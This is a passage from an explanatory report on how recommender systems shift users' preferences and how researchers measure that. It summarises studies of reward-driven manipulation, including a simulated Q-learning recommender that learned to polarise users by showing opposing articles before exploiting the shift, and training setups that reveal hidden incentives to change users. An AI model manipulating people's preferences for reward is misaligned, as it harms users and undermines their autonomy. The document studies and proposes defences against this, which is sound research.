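The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment ran early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Participants spent about half of the time the limits saved on other apps on the same phone. More importantly, the experiment never varied the ranking algorithm. Its baseline is the same person without temptation, so we can't tell how much of the 31% comes from the feed. A follow-up could offer limits to a random half of the users on each of two feeds. If the limits cut use more on one feed, that feed probably causes more unwanted use.

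### Wellbeing and money

The same experiment shows how much the choice of outcome matters:

| Outcome | Effect of bonus | Effect of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of the six apps | −56 minutes | −22 minutes |
| Gap between actual and ideal phone use | 0.41 SD better | 0.23 SD better |
| Overall wellbeing | 0.09 SD better | 0.04 SD better (not significant) |
| Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression | No significant change | No significant change |

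A researcher who measured happiness would have found no effect, while one who measured the gap between people's actual and ideal use would have found a large benefit. But part of that benefit is automatic. If Dana wants to use her phone for two hours a day and someone pays her to cut down from three hours to two, the gap closes whether or not her life improves.

The rise in wellbeing came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. It is also uncertain, because the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 1,900 people per group to detect 0.09 SD reliably, and the bonus group had about 480. The p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.09 when Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

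Wellbeing scales measure things that matter, but people's jobs, families and health also affect their answers, so the effect of a feed is hard to detect. A change in one component also may not show in the overall score. A researcher worried about sleep should make sleep the main outcome rather than rely on a seven-item index that includes it.

Economists often measure the value of a free service by the smallest payment people would accept to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues first asked all 2,743 Facebook users in their study how much they would need to be paid to go four weeks without the site. They then randomly chose some of these users to deactivate their accounts, and checked that they did. Those who deactivated reported higher wellbeing.

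Afterwards, they also asked for 14% less money to give up Facebook, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Some of the original price may have reflected habit, so the usual method may overstate what Facebook is worth to people. Prices have other problems too. A richer person may ask for more money to make the same sacrifice, and Dana may ask for a lot only because all her friends are still on the app.

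Dollar estimates make the effect of the baseline easy to see. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues estimates that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value. The cost estimate compares people's actual use with the use they would have chosen in advance, while the value estimates compare having the platform with not having it. Someone can be better off with an app than without it, but worse off than with a less tempting version.

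### When the system changes what people want

The measures so far rely on Dana's preferences, but the feed may have changed those preferences. If she hated prank videos in January and loves them in June after watching hundreds, it isn't clear whether to judge the feed by her January preferences or her June ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a system that can change what its user values. The system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If the system's reward is the sum of Bob's reactions at the time, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step on.

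In the table of alternatives below, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and mood. R(θ) is the value of a step as judged by someone in that state, and the sum runs over all the steps.

| Whose preferences count | Total to maximise | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Σ R(θₜ) | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀) | Training on a fixed model of what people wanted at the start |
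| Final | Σ R(θ_H) | Chat assistants trained on people's judgements of finished answers |
| Undisturbed, as they would be without the system | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the system) · R(θ) | Proposals to respect natural changes in taste |
| Reflective, or otherwise "correct" | Σ R(θ*) | Proposals to correct for people's cognitive biases |

Scoring a system by Bob's initial preferences removes its incentive to convert him. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system starts, it scores best by showing him conspiracies forever and pulling him back if he begins to doubt. Using initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant following his initial preferences would push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, and his later self scores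 every step at −10.

Judging the system by people's final preferences allows for them getting wiser, but it gives the system even more freedom to change those preferences. Only Bob's opinion at the end matters, so the system is rewarded for converting him even if there is just one step.

Using undisturbed preferences as the standard removes the reward for converting Bob. But it leads to the same mistake about Derek, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant. Under this standard, a system also gets no credit for improving people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which may be the whole purpose of a therapy app.

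Reflective preferences are what Bob would want if he were well informed and had thought about it. Nobody can observe them, so a researcher who uses them has to decide what they are.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards in all. The most cautious one accepts a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach judges it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

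Here EU_θ is the expected total value as judged from state θ. This condition rules out harm to any of the person's possible selves, but in Bob's case only doing nothing satisfies it. It's also unclear what doing nothing means for a feed, since even showing the newest posts first determines what people see.

They find that every standard either allows bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. The mathematics alone can't determine whether the influence on Bob is bad, because the same numbers could describe a student who hates his first music lessons and comes to love them. Most people would approve of the influence in that case.

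A study can still show whether the choice of standard makes a difference. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to feed A or feed B for three months. They ask everyone to rate the same sample of videos from both feeds at the start, at the end, and after a month away from the app. Any difference between the groups' later ratings estimates how feed A changed tastes compared with feed B. If all three sets of ratings favour feed B, the researchers don't need to decide which Dana is right. If the sets disagree, they should report each result and say which one they would act on and why. A rating after a break is easier to obtain than a fully informed opinion, though it isn't necessarily wiser than the earlier ratings.

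### Influence, manipulation and ordinary changes of taste

In the same paper, a system *influences* someone's preferences if they develop differently than they would have without it. That covers good teachers as well as con artists. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that can make influence manipulative:

- *Incentive*: changing the person increases the reward that the system gets in training. An analyst can look for a causal path that runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to its reward.
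- *Intent*: the system changes people as part of a systematic pattern that serves its objective, and not by accident. One test is to alter how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
- *Covertness*: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. Surveys can ask about this, but the question itself may prompt people to say that something happened.
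- *Harm*: the person is worse off than she would have been otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about which of these features manipulation requires. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough, since a system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation also isn't always harmful. For example, many more people register as organ donors when a form makes donation the default, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some people call this beneficial manipulation, while others think it is harmful because it bypasses people's reasoning.

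A researcher can find out whether a feed makes Dana lose sleep without settling questions about the system's incentives or intent. Dana would be just as tired if she lost the same half hour to a feed with no incentive to change her. Evidence about incentives and intent is more useful for predicting whether the problem will get worse as the system gets better at raising its reward.

A shift in someone's preferences is not necessarily harm. Tastes change all the time, often for the better, and a news feed that never changed anyone's beliefs would be useless. This is a good argument against using people's initial preferences as the baseline, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the manipulation paper. It is a weaker argument against comparing two randomised groups, because both groups will also change for ordinary reasons. Researchers would still need a further argument to call a difference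 between the groups harmful.

Protecting people from their own choices also has drawbacks. In the *Digital Addiction* survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% said their phones made their lives worse. A strict time limit for everyone would restrict the first group to help the second. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues therefore favour measures that help people follow their own long-run preferences and leave them as much choice as possible.

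Researchers can apply the same principle to measurement by letting each person say what counts as harm. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, combined nearly 23 million film ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a site where viewers flag upsetting scenes. Films with blood or gore scored 0.15 points lower on average, on a scale that goes up to 5. But in a random sample of 1,000 users, only 57% gave higher ratings to the films without it, so a ban on gore would displease many of the rest.

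Their measure takes the share of a user's recommendations that carry a warning, divides it by the same share of her past viewing, and subtracts 1. If 10% of the films Dana has watched carry a warning for animal deaths and 15% of her recommendations do, the amplification is 50%. This matters only if she wants to avoid such films, so a researcher can ask her whether she does. The researcher also has to find out whether she watched the recommended films and how they affected her, because the measure doesn't cover either.

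## Checking before release whether a system will change its users

Pinterest and Kuaishou learned how their new rankers affected people by testing them on users. An operator can learn some of this before exposing anyone to a new system. The operator can check whether training rewards the system for changing its users, which requires little more than a description of the reward and the data. The operator can also use existing logs to forecast how users' preferences would change under the new system.

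### How changing a user can pay

Analysts trace incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and an arrow means that one thing affects another. The simplest diagram of a feed has one route from decision to reward:

recommendation → record of the user's clicks → reward

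Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use two students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for opinions and interests that the system can't observe. It also needs an arrow from the recommendation to that circle, because what people read can change what interests them. This creates a longer route:

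recommendation → hidden opinion → later clicks → later reward

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over anything that its decisions can affect and that can in turn affect its reward, which here includes the user's opinion. This becomes a problem if some change of opinion would raise the reward, for example because people with strong opinions click more.

To check a real feed, an analyst lists everything that goes into the reward, then everything about the user that affects those inputs, and marks whatever an earlier recommendation could have changed. The analyst also checks the discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. A myopic system counts only the immediate reward, which arrives before a changed opinion can affect it, so its objective doesn't include the effect of changing the user's opinion. Pinterest's system, with a γ of 0.75, also counts later rewards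 in the same session, so its objective can include that effect.

Operators can't easily stop a system that plans ahead from getting more clicks by changing users' tastes. They can't just remove its record of how users respond, because it needs that record to learn what to recommend. They could instead reward it for the clicks that a fixed model of a user's tastes predicts, so that changing her actual tastes wouldn't increase the reward. But if she becomes interested in politics on her own, her feed will keep treating her as uninterested.

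Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes people's opinions to earn more reward later. They say tampering is *learnable* if the system would gain by affecting the user's opinion. A policy *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone.

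An operator with a simulator can test for exploitation by training one policy on simulated users whose tastes respond to the feed and another on users whose tastes stay fixed, then comparing the two policies' recommendations. The operator should repeat each training several times, because two runs of the same training can also differ by chance.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

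Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning would find such a strategy. The system makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each recommendation is an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the system gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks on it.

A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Every right-wing article she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a random factor that averages more than 1, but that chance can't exceed 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles the same way, and centrists don't change. This rule simplifies a finding from field research that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

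Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the system shows her only left-wing articles, 30 of them get 12 clicks on average. If it first annoys her with seven right-wing articles, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18, which is 50% more.

The experiment used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The system had only six counts for each user, which recorded how many articles from each source it had shown her and how many she had clicked on. It had no data on her opinions. The discount factor was 0.999, so the last click counted about 97% as much as the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning over the neural-network version that companies would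 use, because the basic form provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have missed the tampering strategy because it learned badly.

They trained the system on five types of user and then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each. With left-wing users it went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses revealed which way the user leaned.
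2. For the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them.
3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now further to the left.

The system treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. It mostly showed centrists articles that suited them from the start, since nothing it did would have changed them. The same phases appeared with four types of user who weren't in the training, and retraining kept producing the same strategy.

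A much cruder policy earned a similar reward by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as evidence that safe policies can earn about as much as policies that tamper with users. But, as they partly acknowledge, the crude policy also polarises people, because about three of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side. A better comparison would be a policy that avoids opposing articles once it is clear which way the user leans.

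The simulation shows that a reward for clicks and a long horizon are enough for a system to learn a multi-step manipulation, if one exists. It can't show that one exists on a real platform, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves. A real feed also has millions of items instead of three sources, and its users change for reasons unrelated to the feed, so a manipulation would be harder to learn.

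### Testing whether training finds a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that setting γ to 0 doesn't always solve the problem. The paper calls an incentive *present* if changing people would raise the system's score. A present incentive is *revealed* if the learner would tend to act on it after enough training, and *hidden* if not. Making a ranker myopic hides the incentive without removing it.

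They designed a tiny test to check whether it stays hidden. The learner repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward depends on its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns one point more on the next turn. Cooperating is like showing Dana a video she likes less today because it will make her easier to please tomorrow. A learner with γ = 0 should defect. If it mostly cooperates, the training method has revealed the hidden incentive to it and fails the test.

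A standard myopic method almost always passed the test, but many failures appeared when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy was myopic, but selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

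Even without a population, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time in those three. It usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives a reward of −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting earns a higher reward whatever the previous action was.

So an analyst should run the test on the whole training process, including any step that chooses between finished models. An operator that launches ten myopic rankers and keeps the one with the best monthly retention is also selecting for results over a month. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, but by the same logic the operator might end up with a ranker that changes its users, even if nobody trained it to.

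They also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This lowered cooperation to nearly normal levels in the small test, but cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with few learners.

The check did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations used the service more. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more only above 60% accuracy. A weak early version of a system could therefore look safe even if a better-trained version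 would change users more.

### Why influence remains when the incentive is gone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by changing how training scores an action. They divide the world into ordinary parts and *delicate* ones, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a good outcome and easy for deliberate influence to cause a bad one. Let U be the total reward, a the action, and Z the delicate part. Ordinary training scores the action by U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is how the delicate part develops after action a. A *path-specific objective* uses

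U(a, Z_default)

where Z_default is how it would have developed under some default action. Changing the user then earns nothing, because the calculation leaves the change out.

Their example is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a man is standing on the short path, and the robot can push him into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push him and take the short path. The new objective scores the short path as if he were still standing there, which makes it worth 0, so the robot goes the long way. If he falls in by himself, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a feed trained with this objective could still respond if Dana took up politics on her own.

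The designer of a recommender has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating the user's preferences under a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freezing them at their current value. They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as ordinary. All three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and the trusted-policy version did slightly better than the others. But interests still drifted, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

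A ranker can change its users even if its training never rewards it for doing so. Suppose Dana clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 29% of football videos, and every video she sees on a topic raises her interest in it by one percentage point. A ranker trained only for the next click shows her cooking. After 20 videos she clicks on 50% of cooking videos and still only 29% of football videos. The recommendations were accurate, but they changed her because they were all cooking videos.

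Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though one example is enough to disprove it. If the content that most interests someone also radicalises her, a system that shows it to her will radicalise her even without an incentive to do so.

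Incentive analysis can't show by itself that a system won't change its users. It can identify designs in which better training is likely to make the problem worse, so it is worth doing early. The size of the effect depends on how people respond, and path-specific objectives also need a model of that response. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't identify the quantity their method optimises, except for effects over a single step.

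### Forecasting how preferences will move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-step procedure for learning such a model from the operator's logs.

1. **Collect slates and choices.** A *slate* is the set of items the system offered. For each user, the operator needs every slate and the item she chose from it, ideally under many different policies, because the forecast has to cover feeds that nobody has used yet.
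2. **Assume a choice model.** A list of numbers u describes the user's preferences, and a list x describes an item. The item's value to her is x·u, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Her chance of choosing an item from the slate is proportional to e^(β x·u), where β measures how consistently she picks what she values most.
3. **Train a preference predictor.** A neural network takes her past slates and choices and estimates her current preferences. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices, so nobody has to observe her preferences directly.
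4. **Simulate futures.** The new policy picks a slate, the model draws a choice, and the program adds both to her history and repeats the process. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of her preferences at each step.
5. **Compare with safe shifts.** The analyst chooses some ways of changing that seem unlikely to be harmful, and measures how far the forecast departs from them.

Carroll and colleagues use two reference points for the last step. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is how her preferences would develop under a random feed, which they call *natural preference shifts*. Neither settles which preferences should count. The idea is to flag large departures for a closer look. Their measure is:

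D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ(policy) − xₜ·uₜ(safe) ]

Here xₜ is the item she chooses at step t under the new policy, uₜ(policy) is what she has come to prefer under that policy, and uₜ(safe) is what she would have preferred under the safe alternative.

Suppose the first number in each list stands for cooking and the second for football. The new feed shows Dana only cooking videos, x = (1, 0), and her preferences become (1, 0) as well. Under the safe alternative, they would have been (0.6, 0.8). Each video is worth 1 under the preferences the feed produced and 0.6 under those she would otherwise have had. The difference is 0.4 per step, so D is 4 after ten steps.

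D can miss a large change in Dana's tastes. If the feed showed her videos that mix the two topics in the proportions (0.89, 0.45), each would be worth about 0.89 to her under either set of tastes, so D would be zero even though the two sets differ as much as before. D measures how much the change in her tastes raises the value of what the feed shows her, so an analyst should also report how far her tastes moved.

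### What the simulated tests found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people so they could check its estimates against known preferences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started everyone near the same point. In two regions of the circle, people chose more consistently, which made them easier to please. The random feed moved people towards the nearer region, while the long-horizon policy drove them to the farther one, where engagement could be higher. The myopic policy also pushed them towards the farther region, but less strongly.

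The researchers then trained a third policy with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the items people chose over a session, according to three sets of preferences.

| Judged by | Long-horizon | Myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
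| Sum | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

The sum is 35% worse for the long-horizon policy than for the myopic one, and 40% worse for the myopic policy than for the penalised one. But the long-horizon policy does best of the three on the first row, which is the closest to what operators measure.

The researchers trained the penalised policy to maximise the same sum that they then used to score it, so its lead is less impressive than it looks. Its engagement is 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-horizon policy, a drop the researchers describe as slight. Kuaishou's engineers treat a 0.02% change in retention as important, so few companies would voluntarily accept a 30% loss of engagement. A weaker penalty might reduce engagement less.

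The table assumes perfect knowledge of how the simulated people change. A real operator would have only the learned model, so the researchers also trained policies on that model's simulated users and scored them both ways:

| Policy trained on the learned model | Forecast sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The forecast ranked the two policies correctly, but it gave the worse one more than double its actual score. An operator with a pass mark of 7 would have released that policy. A likely reason for the error is that the policy pushes people into states that are rare in the logs, so the model has little data on them. If so, forecasts will be least reliable for the systems that change people most.

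Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with wrong values of β in its choice model. With a moderate error, its predictions stayed close to those of a benchmark built with exact knowledge of how people change, and they got worse as the error grew. Wrong choice models also predicted people's choices less well, so an operator can pick a better model by comparing its predictions with people's actual choices, without knowing anyone's true preferences.

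That check won't catch every error. Suppose Dana picks cooking over football 83% of the time. If she chooses fairly consistently (β = 4), cooking is worth 0.4 more to her than football, and if she chooses more erratically (β = 1), it is worth 1.6 more. Her clicks fit both cases equally well. If she later picks cooking 95% of the time, she may like it more, or she may just have become more consistent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices.

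### What the forecast takes for granted

The simulated people followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people move towards preferences that are convenient to have, given what they expect to see. The researchers also set up the circle so that a long-horizon policy would gain by shifting people's preferences, as they openly state. This is a reasonable way to test whether the method can detect a shift, but an operator can't use it to learn how large the shifts are on a real platform.

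Other theories lead to different forecasts. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike:

new u ∝ u + η(u·x)x

Here η (eta) is how impressionable the person is, and the result is rescaled to length 1. If Dana's preferences are (0.6, 0.8), η is 0.5 and she sees a pure cooking video, her preferences become about (0.75, 0.66). If the feed keeps showing her cooking, they approach (1, 0). In this model, almost any policy does well by the usual measures, because it can pick one item she mildly likes and repeat it until she loves it. If people get bored instead, repetition has the opposite effect.

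Carroll and colleagues' method has an advantage here because it learns from data how preferences change, instead of fixing the rule in advance. But they tested it in only one simulated world. A useful next test would be to generate logs under several rules, including boredom, and check whether the method forecasts preference changes under each.

The random feed is also a questionable standard for what is natural. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and others that people who follow this like-and-dislike rule and all see the same random content almost certainly split into two opposed camps in the long run. A feed that polarised people as much as the random one does could therefore pass as natural. Nor would people without a recommender watch random videos; they might search for something, ask a friend or watch nothing.

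Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as a stand-in for an ideal user who could see everything on offer and choose freely. But a random feed depends on what is in the catalogue, and if years of click-driven ranking have filled it with clickbait, the feed will be mostly clickbait. An analyst can at least repeat the comparison with a newest-first feed and the operator's current feed, and report whether the order of the policies changes.

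The random feed was also easy to forecast from the simulated logs, because about 40% of the slates in them were exactly the ones a random feed would show. Few operators have shown their users that much random content.

Real users also have a history with the system. If last year's feed already pushed Dana towards cooking, a forecast that starts today will treat her current tastes as her initial ones. The researchers added a second model that infers her initial preferences from her choices, then simulates a different history from that point. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasts.

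The users in these experiments were simulated. Fitting such a model to real logs raises an old problem from economics, which *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of choices on Netflix, describes. If Dana watches a cooking video on Monday and another on Tuesday, the first may have given her a taste for them, or she may already have had it. A model that confuses the two will predict changes that don't happen or miss ones that do. Showing some videos at random helps to separate them. If people randomly shown a cooking video on Monday choose more cooking videos on Tuesday than people who weren't, the video probably had an effect.

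### Simulated users built on language models

Many researchers now build simulated users from large language models. They give the model a description of a person and her history, show it a page of recommendations, and ask what she would do. This method doesn't require a formula for how people choose and can cover situations that aren't in the logs, but the simulated users may not behave like real people.

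*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what people do, using three months of complete Kuaishou records from 200 people, with 2.12 million interactions in all. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, and longer histories did not reliably improve the models' predictions. Stronger models have come out since.

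The kinds of error matter more here than the score. The simulated people were too active, too polite and too similar, and rare or negative behaviour tended to disappear. A study of harm to a small minority needs the people that such a simulator leaves out. If 2% of users react badly to a feed, a simulator that makes everyone behave like a cheerful average user will miss the harm.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much people's interests varied from day to day, using the share of topics that appeared on only one of two consecutive days. The average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the characters in LoCoMo, a synthetic dataset. LoCoMo was built to study long-term memory, not recommendations, so this is weak evidence about simulated feed users, but it does show that simulated people can seem plausible even when their interests change much less than real people's do.

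Simulated users may not follow their descriptions. Designers often give them one trait for what they like and another for how active they are. The activity trait should affect only how long they browse, but *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that it also affects what simulated users seem to like and distorts their satisfaction scores. An operator could then conclude that a feed is better when the simulated users were only more active.

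Even a randomised experiment on simulated users can give misleading results, according to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026). In a real trial, a participant is the same person whichever feed she gets. A language model simulating her has to fill in whatever its description of her leaves out, and may do so differently depending on the feed. If one feed contains more luxury travel, the model may simulate someone richer, so the experiment partly compares different people. To correct for this, the paper tests asking the simulated users about their income, education, religion and other traits, and adjusting for the differences. An analyst can ask such questions in any simulated trial, and has reason to distrust the result if the two groups' answers differ.

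The most useful check is to compare simulated effects with real ones. *AlignUSER* (2026) trained language models on records of human behaviour and predicted people's exact next action about 51% of the time, compared with 8–24% for other simulators. It then simulated 55 past A/B tests from a food platform, and the results correlated positively with the real ones. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) criticises existing simulators for modelling people's behaviour largely in isolation from their situation. Such a simulator could hardly distinguish Dana's lunch break from 2 a.m., when she loses sleep by watching another video.

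A simulator that predicts a user's next action well may still be poor at forecasting behavior over months. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of testing a simulator, using 64,729 real shopping sessions. In *replay*, the simulator predicts each action from the real history up to that point, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. In *rollout*, it continues from its own earlier actions until the session ends, so mistakes can build up. Forecasting a preference shift always requires rollout, so high replay accuracy is weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

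Zhao and colleagues use rollout to check whether the simulated sessions have realistic lengths and outcomes, and whether groups of users differ in behavior as much as they do in reality. They also simulated a policy change that the shopping platform had tested on real customers. Of the simulators they compared, the one they had trained came closest to the real effect. A single comparison can't show how often a simulator gets the size, or even the direction, of an effect right.

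Operators and auditors also need to know why a simulator gave its answer. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma and Ren (2026) describe most current simulators as opaque. They propose giving each simulated user an explicit description and task, recording its decisions, and having real people do the same task for comparison.

These comparisons with real tests use outcomes such as pages visited and shopping behaviour. A simulator could pass them all and still be wrong about how tastes change, and it would not predict effects on Dana's sleep. An operator could test a preference forecast on an A/B test that has already run for several months. The operator would fit the model only to logs from before the test, forecast what each group would choose in the final month, and compare the forecast difference between the groups with the real one. If both groups had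 also rated the same sample of videos at the end, the operator could check the forecast of their tastes as well. A good result would justify trusting the model mainly for policies similar to those in the old test. Carroll and colleagues' forecast was least accurate for the policy that changed people most, and an operator is unlikely to have an old test of a policy like that.

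## Experiments run on the platform

A forecast can't replace testing the feed on real people, and most large operators already have the software to run A/B tests. To find out whether the feed harms anyone, the operator has to choose what to randomise, what to compare the feed with, how long to run the test, and what to measure outside the app.

Most tests randomise individual people, so Dana might get feed A while her neighbour gets feed B. This gives precise results because each person adds a separate comparison. But the results are wrong if Dana's feed also affects her neighbour, in which case it may be better to randomise groups of people or whole countries.

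The baseline determines which cause the test can isolate. Comparing the platform's feed with random posts measures the effect of personalisation, while comparing it with a newest-first feed measures the effect of ranking the posts from accounts that people already follow. To measure the effect of planning ahead, the operator would compare a long-horizon ranker with a myopic version of it (γ = 0). The large experiments described below use other baselines, so none of them isolates the effect of long-horizon training.

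The test has to be long enough to catch slow harm and to cover several rounds of retraining. Early results can be too high because people use something new a lot and then lose interest (*novelty*), or too low because they use it more as they get used to it (*primacy*) (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Novelty and Primacy*). An operator that has already launched a new feed can still keep a small random group of users on the old one for a year.

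Researchers have to use surveys to measure outcomes such as sleep and mood, and they have to survey both groups in the same way. If feed A drives its unhappiest users away and only the remaining ones answer, feed A will look harmless. Researchers should therefore survey everyone they assigned to a feed, including people who have left the platform. They should also ask about other apps, since people who spend less time on one may spend more on another.

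### Newest-first feeds during an election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of people's feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of volunteers got the newest-first feed while the others kept the usual ranking. The researchers also asked participants to take five surveys and share their internet activity outside the platforms, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

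The new feed changed what people saw. The figures come from the research team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with newest-first | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
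| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The volunteers were unusually heavy users. Those with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, so the newest-first feed cut time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to Iyer, people in the newest-first group spent 2.2 hours more on TikTok and 5.6 hours more on YouTube over the whole study.

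Their political attitudes and political knowledge did not change significantly. Two companion experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but also reduced people's knowledge of the news. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had named in advance.

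This is good evidence that changing the ranking for three months does not have a large effect on the politics of the adults who volunteered. But the participants had already used these platforms, perhaps for years. If the usual ranking had changed their views in 2015, removing it in 2020 might not have changed them back. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, gave the short duration and the platforms' long history as possible reasons for the null result. The main outcomes were political, so the result also doesn't show whether the ranking affects sleep or mood.

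Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it had no say over the findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the team's independence.

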